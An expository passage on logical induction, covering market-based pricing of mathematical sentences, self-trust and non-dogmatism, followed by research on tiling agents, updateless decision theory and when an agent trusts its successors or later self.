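Traders' orders depend on today's prices, and those prices must be set so that the orders can't exploit them. Let χ be equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 0.5". If orders could change abruptly with the price, a trader could buy χ at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price, and it would profit whatever the price was. If orders must change continuously with the price, a trader that switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

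The algorithm uses this as follows.

1. List all efficient traders. To do this, go through every pair of a program and a time limit, and stop any program that exceeds its limit.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b. The copy scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any world still allowed.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, the *trading firm*. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b) and starts trading on day k.
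4. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's order gains at most 1/2^n in any world.

With these weights, the firm can never lose more than 2. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies with a limited budget would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 on the others, so the firm would exploit the market. But step 4 keeps the firm's total gains below 1. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

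Step 4 relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also supplied truth values for finitely many sentences in Łukasiewicz logic. An adjustment rule takes any prices for the sentences in the firm's order and adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At these prices the firm buys only shares priced at 1 and sells only shares priced at 0, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to meet the limit of 1/2^n.

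Suppose the firm buys 4 × (0.5 − price) shares of χ, so it sells when the price is above 0.5. The adjustment leaves a price of 0.5 unchanged. Now suppose the firm instead buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The adjustment turns every price below 0.5 into 1 and every other price into 0, so no price stays the same. This is why the algorithm needs continuous traders.

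The algorithm does not depend on what the sentences mean. If we number the sentences in a fixed order, its only information about arithmetic is reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

### Learning ahead of the proofs

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to Aₙ on day n, written Pₙ(Aₙ), approaches 1 as n grows, even if the prover publishes Aₙ long after day n. This is stronger than assigning probability 1 to every theorem in the limit, which a program can do by starting every sentence at 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof appears.

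To see why, suppose the price of Aₙ on day n were below 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the prover to publish the theorem, and then buy the next underpriced share. It would never hold more than one unsettled share, and it would gain at least 0.1 each round.

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove it for each input n by running the program, but that may take far longer than n days. The price on day n of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows. The prices of the three possible outputs also eventually add up to about 1, before anyone has computed which is correct.

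When no efficient method can predict which sentences in a list are true, their prices approach the overall fraction that are true. If the far digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

A good record is harder to define. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group has its own unpredictable digit. If the digit is even, every sentence in the group is true, and otherwise every sentence is false. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But if a group of a billion sentences turns out true, nearly all the sentences priced at 0.5 so far will have been true, and a later group may reverse this. For lists like this one, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error returns close to zero again and again. The error stays close to zero if the inductor spaces its predictions far enough apart to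 learn each result before making the next.

### Knowing today's prices

Because a program computes the prices Pₙ, a formula of arithmetic, Prₙ, can define them. Sentences about prices are therefore ordinary sentences of arithmetic. They have prices of their own, and the inductor needs no special axioms for them.

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can write down, and let δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on be margins, also efficiently computable, that shrink to 0. Then there are errors ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on, which also shrink to 0, such that for every n:

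- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ(a < Prₙ("Aₙ") < b) > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies outside the range from a − δₙ to b + δₙ, then Pₙ(a < Prₙ("Aₙ") < b) < εₙ.

The inductor learns to accept true reports about its current prices and reject false ones, except when the price is very close to a or b. Anyone can eventually check such a report by running the pricing algorithm, so if true reports stayed underpriced, a trader could buy them and profit once the prover confirmed them. The exception arises because a continuous trader has to phase in its purchases near a and b, so it cannot act fully on a report that is only just true.

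The inductor satisfies a version of the converse of outer reflection, which Christiano's agent lacked. However, it is never completely certain of a true report on any given date, whereas outer reflection made Christiano's agent completely certain of every true report.

The same theorem can be used to handle liar-like sentences. Choose a number p between 0 and 1, and for each n let χₙ be equivalent to Prₙ("χₙ") < p, or "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p:

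1. Suppose the price of χₙ on day n is below p by some definite amount on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ is true, and a trader can recognise them from the price. The inductor therefore learns to give χₙ a price near 1 on such days, which contradicts the supposition that the price is below p.
2. Suppose the price is above p by a definite amount on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ is false, so the inductor learns to give it a price near 0, which is also a contradiction.
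3. So for any definite amount, the price differs from p by more than that amount on only finitely many days.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at ten tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are confident at ten that the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, so the claim is false. If you are confident that it is false, your probability is below 80%, so it is true. As ten o'clock approaches, your probability has to settle so close to 80% that you can't tell which side it will be on.

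If p is 0.8, the price on day n may be 0.79999 or 0.80001. The proportion of days on which the price is below 0.8 repeatedly returns close to 80%, because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference. After day n, the exact price can be computed, which settles χₙ, and the price of χₙ then moves towards 0 or 1. Christiano's agent faced a similar sentence with a threshold of 0.3, and had to believe that the probability it assigned to the sentence might be infinitesimally far from the threshold. The inductor's price differs from the threshold by an ordinary fraction, which can be computed.

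### Trusting later prices

An agent that plans to think for longer needs some view of its future probabilities. On day n, the inductor may be uncertain what its price for Aₙ will be on a later day m, where m depends on n, such as n + 1 or 2^n. By one theorem, as n grows, the price of Aₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expected value, on day n, of the price on day m. The inductor therefore learns not to hold a low price now while expecting a higher one later.

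The self-trust theorem is stronger because it applies to particular values that the later price might take. It uses a softened version of the condition "the price of Aₙ on day m is above p". Let W be a number that is 0 if that price is at most p, rises steadily as the price goes from p to p + δₙ, and is 1 if the price is higher still. Let Eₙ(X) be the expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1. We calculate it as the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". If we count Aₙ as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem is:

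Eₙ(Aₙ × W) ≳ p × Eₙ(W).

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but any shortfall shrinks to 0 as n grows. In words, given that my later probability for A will be above p, my probability for A now is at least about p. For example, let p be 0.9, and suppose the inductor gives probability 0.2 to W being 1 and 0.8 to W being 0. Then it gives a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to A being true and W being 1, even if its probability for A today is only 0.3.

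The proof runs as follows.

1. By day m, the inductor knows its price for Aₙ on that day up to a small margin, so it can treat W as a known number. Eₘ(Aₙ × W) is therefore close to Pₘ(Aₙ) × W.
2. W is above 0 only if Pₘ(Aₙ) is above p, so Pₘ(Aₙ) × W is at least p × W.
3. So on day m the inequality holds, apart from a small error.
4. Suppose it failed by a definite amount on infinitely many of the earlier days n. A trader could then buy the left side cheaply, sell the right side, and reverse the trade at a profit on day m. So the inequality also holds on day n, apart from an error that shrinks to 0.

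The theorem is weak for unlikely conditions. If Eₙ(W) shrinks to 0, both sides of the inequality may be smaller than the permitted error, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

### Comparison with van Fraassen's principle

Van Fraassen's principle applies to the exact value of the later probability, with no softened threshold. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the examples used against the principle resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. A logical inductor cannot foresee such a disturbance recurring for ever in its own prices. If its later prices went wrong in a pattern that an efficient trader could recognise, that trader would exploit them then. The theorem therefore supports trust in later prices only if those prices also meet the logical induction criterion.

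Self-reference is a separate difficulty, and it makes van Fraassen's principle fail even for present probabilities. Deferring to a later day's price helps with sentences about today's price. By a late enough day m, the inductor can compute today's price and determine whether the sentence is true, so its price for the sentence on day m can reflect the answer. Deferring to a later day also makes the principle more informative. On day n the inductor can already estimate its current price to within a small margin, so the exact price would add little information.

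Waiting for a later day's price does not help when the sentence is about that price. Let Aₙ be equivalent to "the price of Aₙ on day m is below 0.5". The price on day m will be very close to 0.5, and the inductor learns to predict this.

| Condition on the price on day m | Probability of the condition today | Probability of Aₙ given the condition | What trust would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5, with a sharp threshold | about 0.5 | about 0 | at least 0.5 |
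| Above 0.49, with a softened threshold | close to 1 | about 0.5 | at least 0.49 |

In the first row, the condition is the negation of Aₙ, so the inductor would be wrong to defer to its later price. If we also soften the threshold at 0.5, the theorem holds because W is close to 0. The later price may exceed 0.5, but by far less than δₙ, the width over which W rises from 0 to 1.

The inductor can thus disagree with its later self about a paradoxical sentence if the condition states exactly which side of the threshold the later price is on. It defers to its later self again if the condition leaves a small margin. Related theorems allow any continuous condition on the later price. For example, if a softened condition places that price between 0.2 and 0.3, the inductor's current probability for the sentence, given that condition, should lie in about the same range, provided the condition is not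 too unlikely. Christiano's agent could violate even this requirement.

### Coherence in the limit

On any particular day, the prices may break the laws of probability. On day 17, "A and B" might be priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, because the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these sentences. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market meets the logical induction criterion, so we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

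In the limit, the prices are consistent and obey the finite laws of probability:

- Every price settles down. If the price of A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy at the low prices and sell at the high ones for ever.
- Theorems approach 1 and refutable sentences approach 0. Otherwise a trader could buy or sell them every day after the prover had settled them.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the other two. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side of this equation and sell the dearer one.

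The limiting prices therefore satisfy the form of compositionality suited to probabilities. For sentences that an efficient program can list, the inductor also learns to assign prices that approximately satisfy such laws long before the prover proves or disproves the sentences.

### Doubts that never disappear

Countable additivity fails because of the *non-dogmatism* theorem, under which any sentence A that the theory does not refute has a limiting price above 0. If the price approached 0 instead, a trader with a budget of 1 could spend 1/2 on a share when the price fell to 1/2, 1/4 on another when it fell to 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than 1, but its number of shares would grow without bound. Because the theory never refutes A, there is always an allowed world in which every share is worth 1, so the trader would exploit the market.

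Now let A be "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute A, so the limiting price of A is above 0. But PA refutes "n codes a proof of 0=1" for each number n, so each of these sentences has a limiting price of 0, like the tickets in the infinite lottery.

We can again describe the limiting prices as weights on complete theories. Some of this weight goes to theories that contain "PA is inconsistent", which are ω-inconsistent. In fact, all of it goes to ω-inconsistent theories. The only complete, ω-consistent theory that extends PA is the set of all arithmetical truths. If that set had positive weight, we could use the limiting prices to define it in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

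Christiano's distribution also gives all its weight to ω-inconsistent theories, and his agent is certain of the false sentence ρ. A logical inductor over PA, by contrast, is non-dogmatic, so it assigns limiting probability 1 only to theorems of PA. If PA is sound, the inductor is therefore not certain of any falsehood in the limit, though it still gives some falsehoods positive probability.

We can see the difference with a sentence ρ equivalent to "the limiting price of ρ is below 1". If PA proved ρ, the limiting price would be 1 and ρ would be false, so PA, if sound, does not prove ρ. By non-dogmatism, the limiting price is then below 1, and ρ is true. Outer reflection would require the limiting prices to assign 1 to this fact about themselves, and therefore to ρ, but ρ's limiting price is below 1. The inductor eventually estimates its daily prices closely, but its limiting prices do not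 describe themselves in the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues knowingly gave up countable additivity. They cite a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that no computable process can approximate probabilities that are non-dogmatic, coherent in even a weak sense, and certain of every generalisation whose instances have all been confirmed. Non-dogmatism is valuable for an agent that may need to adopt new axioms, because an agent that had already ruled out a sentence could not learn from it by conditioning. For any sentence B that is consistent with the theory, the inductor's prices conditional on B also form a logical inductor, now for the theory with B added. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor even gives positive probability to all the infinitely many ZFC axioms being true together.

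### Trusting PA up to any stated length

The lasting doubt about PA has little effect on what the inductor expects from actual computations. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the price on day n of

"no proof of 0=1 in PA has at most f(n) symbols"

approaches 1. The same holds for any other consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms, including theories stronger than the one the prover uses. An inductor over PA can therefore come to expect that searches for a contradiction in ZFC will fail within any such bound, although PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

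Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would achieve this much, but it would also mean accepting inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are extremely long. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to recognise them. As n grows, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1, even when the prover will take far longer to find the contradiction.

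A logical inductor has the same combination of confidence and doubt about programs that run forever. Suppose a program never stops but PA cannot prove this. The probability the inductor assigns to "it eventually stops" remains above 0, while the probability it assigns on day n to "it stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0. An agent with these beliefs would think a search for a contradiction was unlikely to succeed by a stated deadline, but would always assign some probability to its succeeding eventually.

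### Guarantees without deadlines

Apart from coherence in the limit, the theorems describe what happens as n grows, but give no bound on how large n must be. The inductor learns each pattern after some finite number of days, but this number may be enormous, and until then its prices for the sentences concerned may be useless.

Better analysis could improve some of these rates, but no logical inductor over a theory like PA can have a computable deadline for all theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence A and each margin, a day after which the price of A must stay within that margin of 1 if A is a theorem. We could then search at the same time for a proof of A and for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is outside that margin. If A is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the second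 search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for such a theory.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check whether a list of prices is acceptable, it considers every combination of truth values for the sentences in the trading firm's order. Just 300 sentences have more than 10^90 combinations, and the algorithm may have to try many lists. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with Solomonoff induction, which has helped researchers understand practical methods of prediction even though no program can carry it out. They suggest that a version with simple traders and approximate prices might work in some limited domain, but they had not tested this.

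Two further gaps matter for an agent that makes decisions. We cannot direct the algorithm to work on one conjecture, or on the few sentences that bear on an urgent choice. It also does not guarantee reasonable probabilities for what would follow from an assumption that turns out to be impossible. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could say sensibly what would follow if it were false. Once the prover has proved the theorem, the probability that it is false approaches 0, and probabilities conditional on its being false need not be reasonable. An agent that runs a fixed program faces the same problem when it compares its options, because it has to consider what would happen if its program chose an action that it does not in fact choose.

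## Agents that trust successors by expected value

A logical inductor learns to defer to its later prices, but it makes no decisions. An agent that builds a successor, or leaves a decision to its own later self, has to judge whether that is a good choice. Agents that act only on proof tried to establish in advance that the successor's reasoning was sound, and the Löbian obstacle stopped them. An agent that maximises expected utility can instead compare how well it expects to do by fixing the choice now with how well it expects to do by leaving it to the successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach, partly because expected value seems to describe how agents behave better than a search for proofs that every action is safe.

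### Relying on choices one cannot predict

The agent usually can't answer this question by working out what the successor will do, because an agent that could do that would hardly need a successor. Fallenstein and Soares used the name *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor whose actions one cannot predict in detail. Similarly, someone who asks a grandmaster to take over a game of chess can't predict the moves in detail, and expects them to be good only because of what they know about the player in general.

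Standard decision theory can't model an agent reasoning about a successor whose choices it can't predict, because the theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that if such an agent knows its later choices will be rational, it already knows which policy it will follow. Reflective oracles don't help either, since they let agents look ahead to each other's outputs. The proof-based agents did reason about successors they could not predict, but they were satisficers, which accept any action that is good enough.

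### Two updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study agents that look for the best action. They say an agent *trusts* its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. A design *tiles* if its earlier versions trust its later ones, so that the design repeats over time.

Many expected utility maximisers do not tile. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to modify itself so that it will pay. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) avoids the conflict by judging every choice with the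 expectations the agent had at the outset.

A policy assigns an action to each observation. UDT has two versions:

- *UDT 1.1* adopts the policy π with the highest expected utility, given that π is the agent's policy.
- *UDT 1.0* chooses one action at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility, given "I do a when I observe o".

UDT 1.1 tiles almost trivially. The proof assumes *Policy Fairness*: if policies π₁ and π₂ lead to the same behaviour once all modifications have taken effect, then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂), where u is utility. For every policy that modifies the agent, another policy produces the same behaviour without modification and has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this involves no real trust, because the agent has settled all its later choices in one enormous calculation.

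UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. It always knows which press it is making, so it chooses each press separately. Let q be its probability that its other press is green, whatever it does now. The expected payoff in dollars is then 10q for green and 5(1 − q) for red. If q is 0.1, green is worth $1 and red $4.50, so it presses red both times and gets $5. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the other time, it would expect $10, so it would prefer to modify itself.

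One can exclude such cases by assumption. *Policy Coordination* says that if a policy π is at least as good as the agent's actual policy π*, then each action of π also looks at least as good by itself:

if E(u | π) ≥ E(u | π*), then E(u | π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o)) for every observation o.

The buttons violate this assumption, because always pressing green is the better policy but each green press looks worse. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem because it derives the agent's trust from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. In their main theorem, they try to derive that trust from what the agent knows about how it makes decisions.

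### The main theorem

Let V(a, b) be the expected utility given that the agent does a now and b at some later observation, and V(a) the expected utility given only that it does a now. Here a is always an action that does not modify the agent. The agent can describe its later action in two ways:

- J is the later half of the best pair, meaning the pair (a, b) with the highest V(a, b).
- K is the later action with the highest expected utility by itself.

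The agent can reason about J and K without knowing which actions they are. For example, V(a, J) is the expected utility given that the agent does a now and will later do whatever J turns out to be. Let m be a modification that forces the later action bₘ, and let m₀ be performing the same steps without changing anything.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification fixes the action at one other observation, and that action is not itself a modification | m forces bₘ and nothing else |
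| Fine-Grained Fairness | A modification is worth as much as imitating it and later doing what it would have forced | V(m) = V(m₀, bₘ) |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the later action to the description J is worth at least as much as the best pair of specific actions | max V(a, J) ≥ max V(a, b) |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later half of the best pair is also the best later action by itself | P(J = K) = 1 |
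| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will later take the action that is best by itself | P(later action = K) = 1 |

The theorem is that under these assumptions UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any modification. The proof has five steps:

1. V(m) = V(m₀, bₘ), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m₀, bₘ) ≤ max V(a, b), because m₀ and bₘ are one of the pairs.
3. max V(a, b) ≤ max V(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
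4. max V(a, J) = max V(a, K), by Action Coordination.
5. max V(a, K) = max V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So V(m) is at most max V(a), the value of the best action that leaves the agent as it is.

Suppose an agent looks after a leaking pipe. This evening it will either patch the pipe, which is worth 6, or replace it, which is worth 8. This morning it can modify itself to guarantee either action.

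| Choice this morning | Action this evening | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire itself to patch | patch | 6 |
| Rewire itself to replace | replace | 8 |
| Leave itself alone | whatever the evening calculation selects | at least 8 |

The agent has no reason to rewire itself, and the proof doesn't require the agent to know which action the evening calculation will select. In the button problem, the proof fails at step 4. The best pair is green and green, so J is green, but when q is 0.1 the best action by itself is red.

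The agent does need to know how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement. The theorem also uses the same expectations in the morning and the evening, so it leaves out the case where the agent learns something by thinking in between. Such learning is the main reason to postpone a decision.

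Modification is also severely restricted, since a modification always works and changes only one later action. According to *understanding trust project update*, Demski's follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* relaxes the assumption that modifications always work by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

### When the agent knows its later choices only roughly

If the agent with the leaking pipe expected its evening choice to be worth only 7.5, it would rewire itself to replace the pipe and gain 0.5. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a response to the theorem, shows that the proof does not amplify such errors. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

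The agent may also be unsure whether it will follow its decision procedure. Step 5 replaces the condition "I do a now and K later" with "I do a now". If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the agent assigns a 5% probability to departing from its procedure under each condition, this step adds at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 to the error. Uncertainty about Action Coordination has a similar effect at step 4.

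These bounds cover one decision about one later choice. A long series of modifications can be much worse. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that a perfectly rational agent will not modify itself if it judges the future by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agent can earn up to 1 at each step and multiplies the value of each further step by a discount factor γ. If its choices can fall short of the best by ε, the loss after t steps of possible modification can be as large as

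ε / γ^(t−1), up to the whole attainable value of 1/(1 − γ).

The agent discounts a loss of this size at step t to only ε at the start, so it may accept a modification that causes the loss. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound reaches the maximum attainable value of 10 at step 67. Errors in the agent's utility function, beliefs or discount factor don't build up in this way. For example, if the utility function is off by 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.2 at any stage, because it still optimises nearly the right goal.

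Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, with unlimited modification and no human correction, and do not predict that typical agents will deteriorate so fast. But their result shows that discounting, which earlier stopped agents from putting off the button forever, also makes an agent give little weight to damage to its distant successors.

### Which assumptions require exact self-knowledge?

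Liar-like sentences such as G, which means "my probability for G is below 0.3", rule out naive reflection, under which an agent knows all its own expectations exactly. An agent with that knowledge would know which action J was, so V(a, J) would be the value of a specific pair and Faith in Joint Argmax would be easy to satisfy.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure raises a similar problem because it requires the agent to be certain exactly how its own expectations compare. Christiano's logic allows this certainty when one action leads by a definite amount, but not always when two are tied. Demski and colleagues suggest using that logic to make their theorem rigorous, though they note that no practical agent could compute the probabilities.

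The fairness assumption concerns the world as well as the agent. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at such a theorem, describes a game of matching pennies against a predictor that always wins. An agent that evaluates heads and tails while holding the predictor's guess fixed may value each at 0.5. Yet it values "whatever I choose" at 0, because it always loses, so it would hand the choice to a program that the predictor does not anticipate. An agent that conditions on its choice, as UDT does, values all three options at 0.

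Even a fair environment can give an agent a reason to hand over control. Suppose the environment rewards performing a dance that the agent half remembers and another program knows perfectly. Running that program then has a higher expected value than any particular movement the agent could choose. The earlier proof therefore requires that the agent can compute the program's next move and copy it. This condition is hard to meet if the successor is supposed to be more capable than the agent.

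### What a logical inductor can supply

A logical inductor can satisfy some of these conditions approximately. "My action on day n is the one my procedure ranks highest" is a provable fact about the agent's program, so the inductor learns to give such statements probabilities near 1 before it knows the actions. *Probabilistic Tiling* also argues that the inductor should come to assign the same value to "the action I take" as to the specific action it takes, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

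The self-trust theorem helps connect present expectations with later ones, but it guarantees little about unlikely conditions, and comparing actions requires conditioning on actions that the agent almost never takes. The usual remedy is to explore, which means occasionally trying an action that does not look best. If the probability of trying it on day n is 1/n, the agent tries it infinitely often, but ever more rarely. If the probability is 1/n², the agent may stop after a few attempts. But the proof requires that the agent know its own procedure, and exploration undermines that knowledge because an agent that explores does not always take the action it ranks highest.

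UDT creates two further problems. First, it relies on the agent's initial expectations, and an inductor's first prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns by thinking unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, the agent sees some practice tosses of a coin with unknown bias before the predictor makes its offer. If the predictor takes these tosses into account, an agent using UDT 1.1 does too, and pays only if it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11.

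Second, UDT must assign probabilities to the agent's possible later states of belief. A sentence that lists all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to price such long sentences so that each day's revision is an ordinary update on new evidence. However, his rules permit an inductor whose prices for these sentences imply that its beliefs will never change, so every actual change has probability 0. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional rules would yield a more realistic theorem.

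### Learning to rely on one's own choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach. Their learner faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward it will get, and it need not estimate the rewards of the other options. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends a choice and promises a reward. The learner must satisfy two conditions:

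- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must test it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose that one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that compares the two payoffs runs into a contradiction, because once it knows its choice, the other option is better. The bounded learner avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" is always accurate, so the learner's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. By the first condition, its average reward must then be at least 1/2, which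 requires taking the first option nearly every time. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for the second option fails every test, because that option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

The two conditions provide a learned form of Faith in Joint Argmax. The learner estimates the value of whatever it chooses, and this estimate must eventually match the reward that any reliable rule predicts. Programs with limited computing power can satisfy both conditions. But the learner considers only the reward for the present decision, whereas building a successor matters mainly for its effect on later decisions.

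*Tiling Without Omniscience* avoids this by treating the present and later choices as one pair, which the agent faces repeatedly. If the agent's estimates track the actual rewards, the average apparent advantage of a modification shrinks to zero. One version of the proof also assumes that the agent's action in one situation gives no evidence about its action in the other. Another version replaces this assumption with a commitment to try every pair infinitely often. The agent can do this without modifying itself, because it can imitate a modification by later taking the action that the modification would have forced.

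This learner compares whole pairs, so it avoids the coordination problem much as UDT 1.1 does. The guarantee also covers only the average, which would still approach zero if a tempting modification appeared on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever. If modifications are permanent, one such day is enough to end the series. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

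### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the button problem, pressing green is better if q is above 1/3. An agent nearly certain of pressing green the other time presses green both times, and an agent nearly certain of pressing red presses red both times. Both beliefs are accurate, but the first agent earns $10 and the second earns $5. As with the truth-teller, the facts don't determine which belief is right until the agent has one.

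More evidence about itself will not help an agent that expects to press red, since all the evidence confirms that expectation. The agent can choose between the two beliefs only by their consequences. Alice, whose promotion depended on her lack of confidence, had no fully accurate credence to adopt, but this agent can follow its goals without giving up accuracy if it considers only beliefs that would come true. UDT 1.1 makes this choice by comparing policies, but a realistic agent has too many policies to compare.

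Learning does not reliably lead to the better belief. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their learners, when playing a game against each other, can settle on any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Two learners who each press one button could therefore settle on green or on red. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could settle on mutual defection or on cooperation, which the agents with reflective oracles could not reach.

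Exploration helps when the problem repeats and the agent can try both choices together. It also protects against the cosmic ray problem, which involves another self-confirming belief. An agent believes that it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects the action to go badly, never takes it, and never discovers that it is harmless.

### Does expected value presuppose trust?

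The agent with the leaking pipe does not modify itself because it expects its evening choice to be worth at least 8. But in expecting this, it already trusts its evening choice. Faith in Joint Argmax is a general statement of that trust, so one can object that the theorem assumes what it was supposed to explain.

Demski and colleagues largely concede this, calling the assumption rather strong and hoping to replace it with a realistic account of how an agent reasons under limited computation. Their theorem still improves on the proof-based approach, because an expected utility maximiser can consistently expect its later choice to be a good one, at least in simple problems like that of the pipe. An agent that acts on proof would become inconsistent if it added the corresponding assumption, the soundness schema for its own theory. The bounded learner goes further, because its confidence in its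 choices has to come from a record of promises and rewards.

Neither result shows that the agent's expectations about a unique or endless task are correct. Suppose each agent in the button story is certain that a later agent will press the button, whatever it does itself. Each of its options then has an expected value of 1, so no modification looks better than waiting. The theorem's conclusion holds, and nobody presses it. *Probabilistic Tiling* leaves open what its own agents would do in this case.

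Demski has since changed the question again. According to *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of his research at its training programme for AI safety researchers, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. Because the two inductors have different expectations, the first can't assume that the second will judge actions as it would. It needs another reason to expect the second to choose well.
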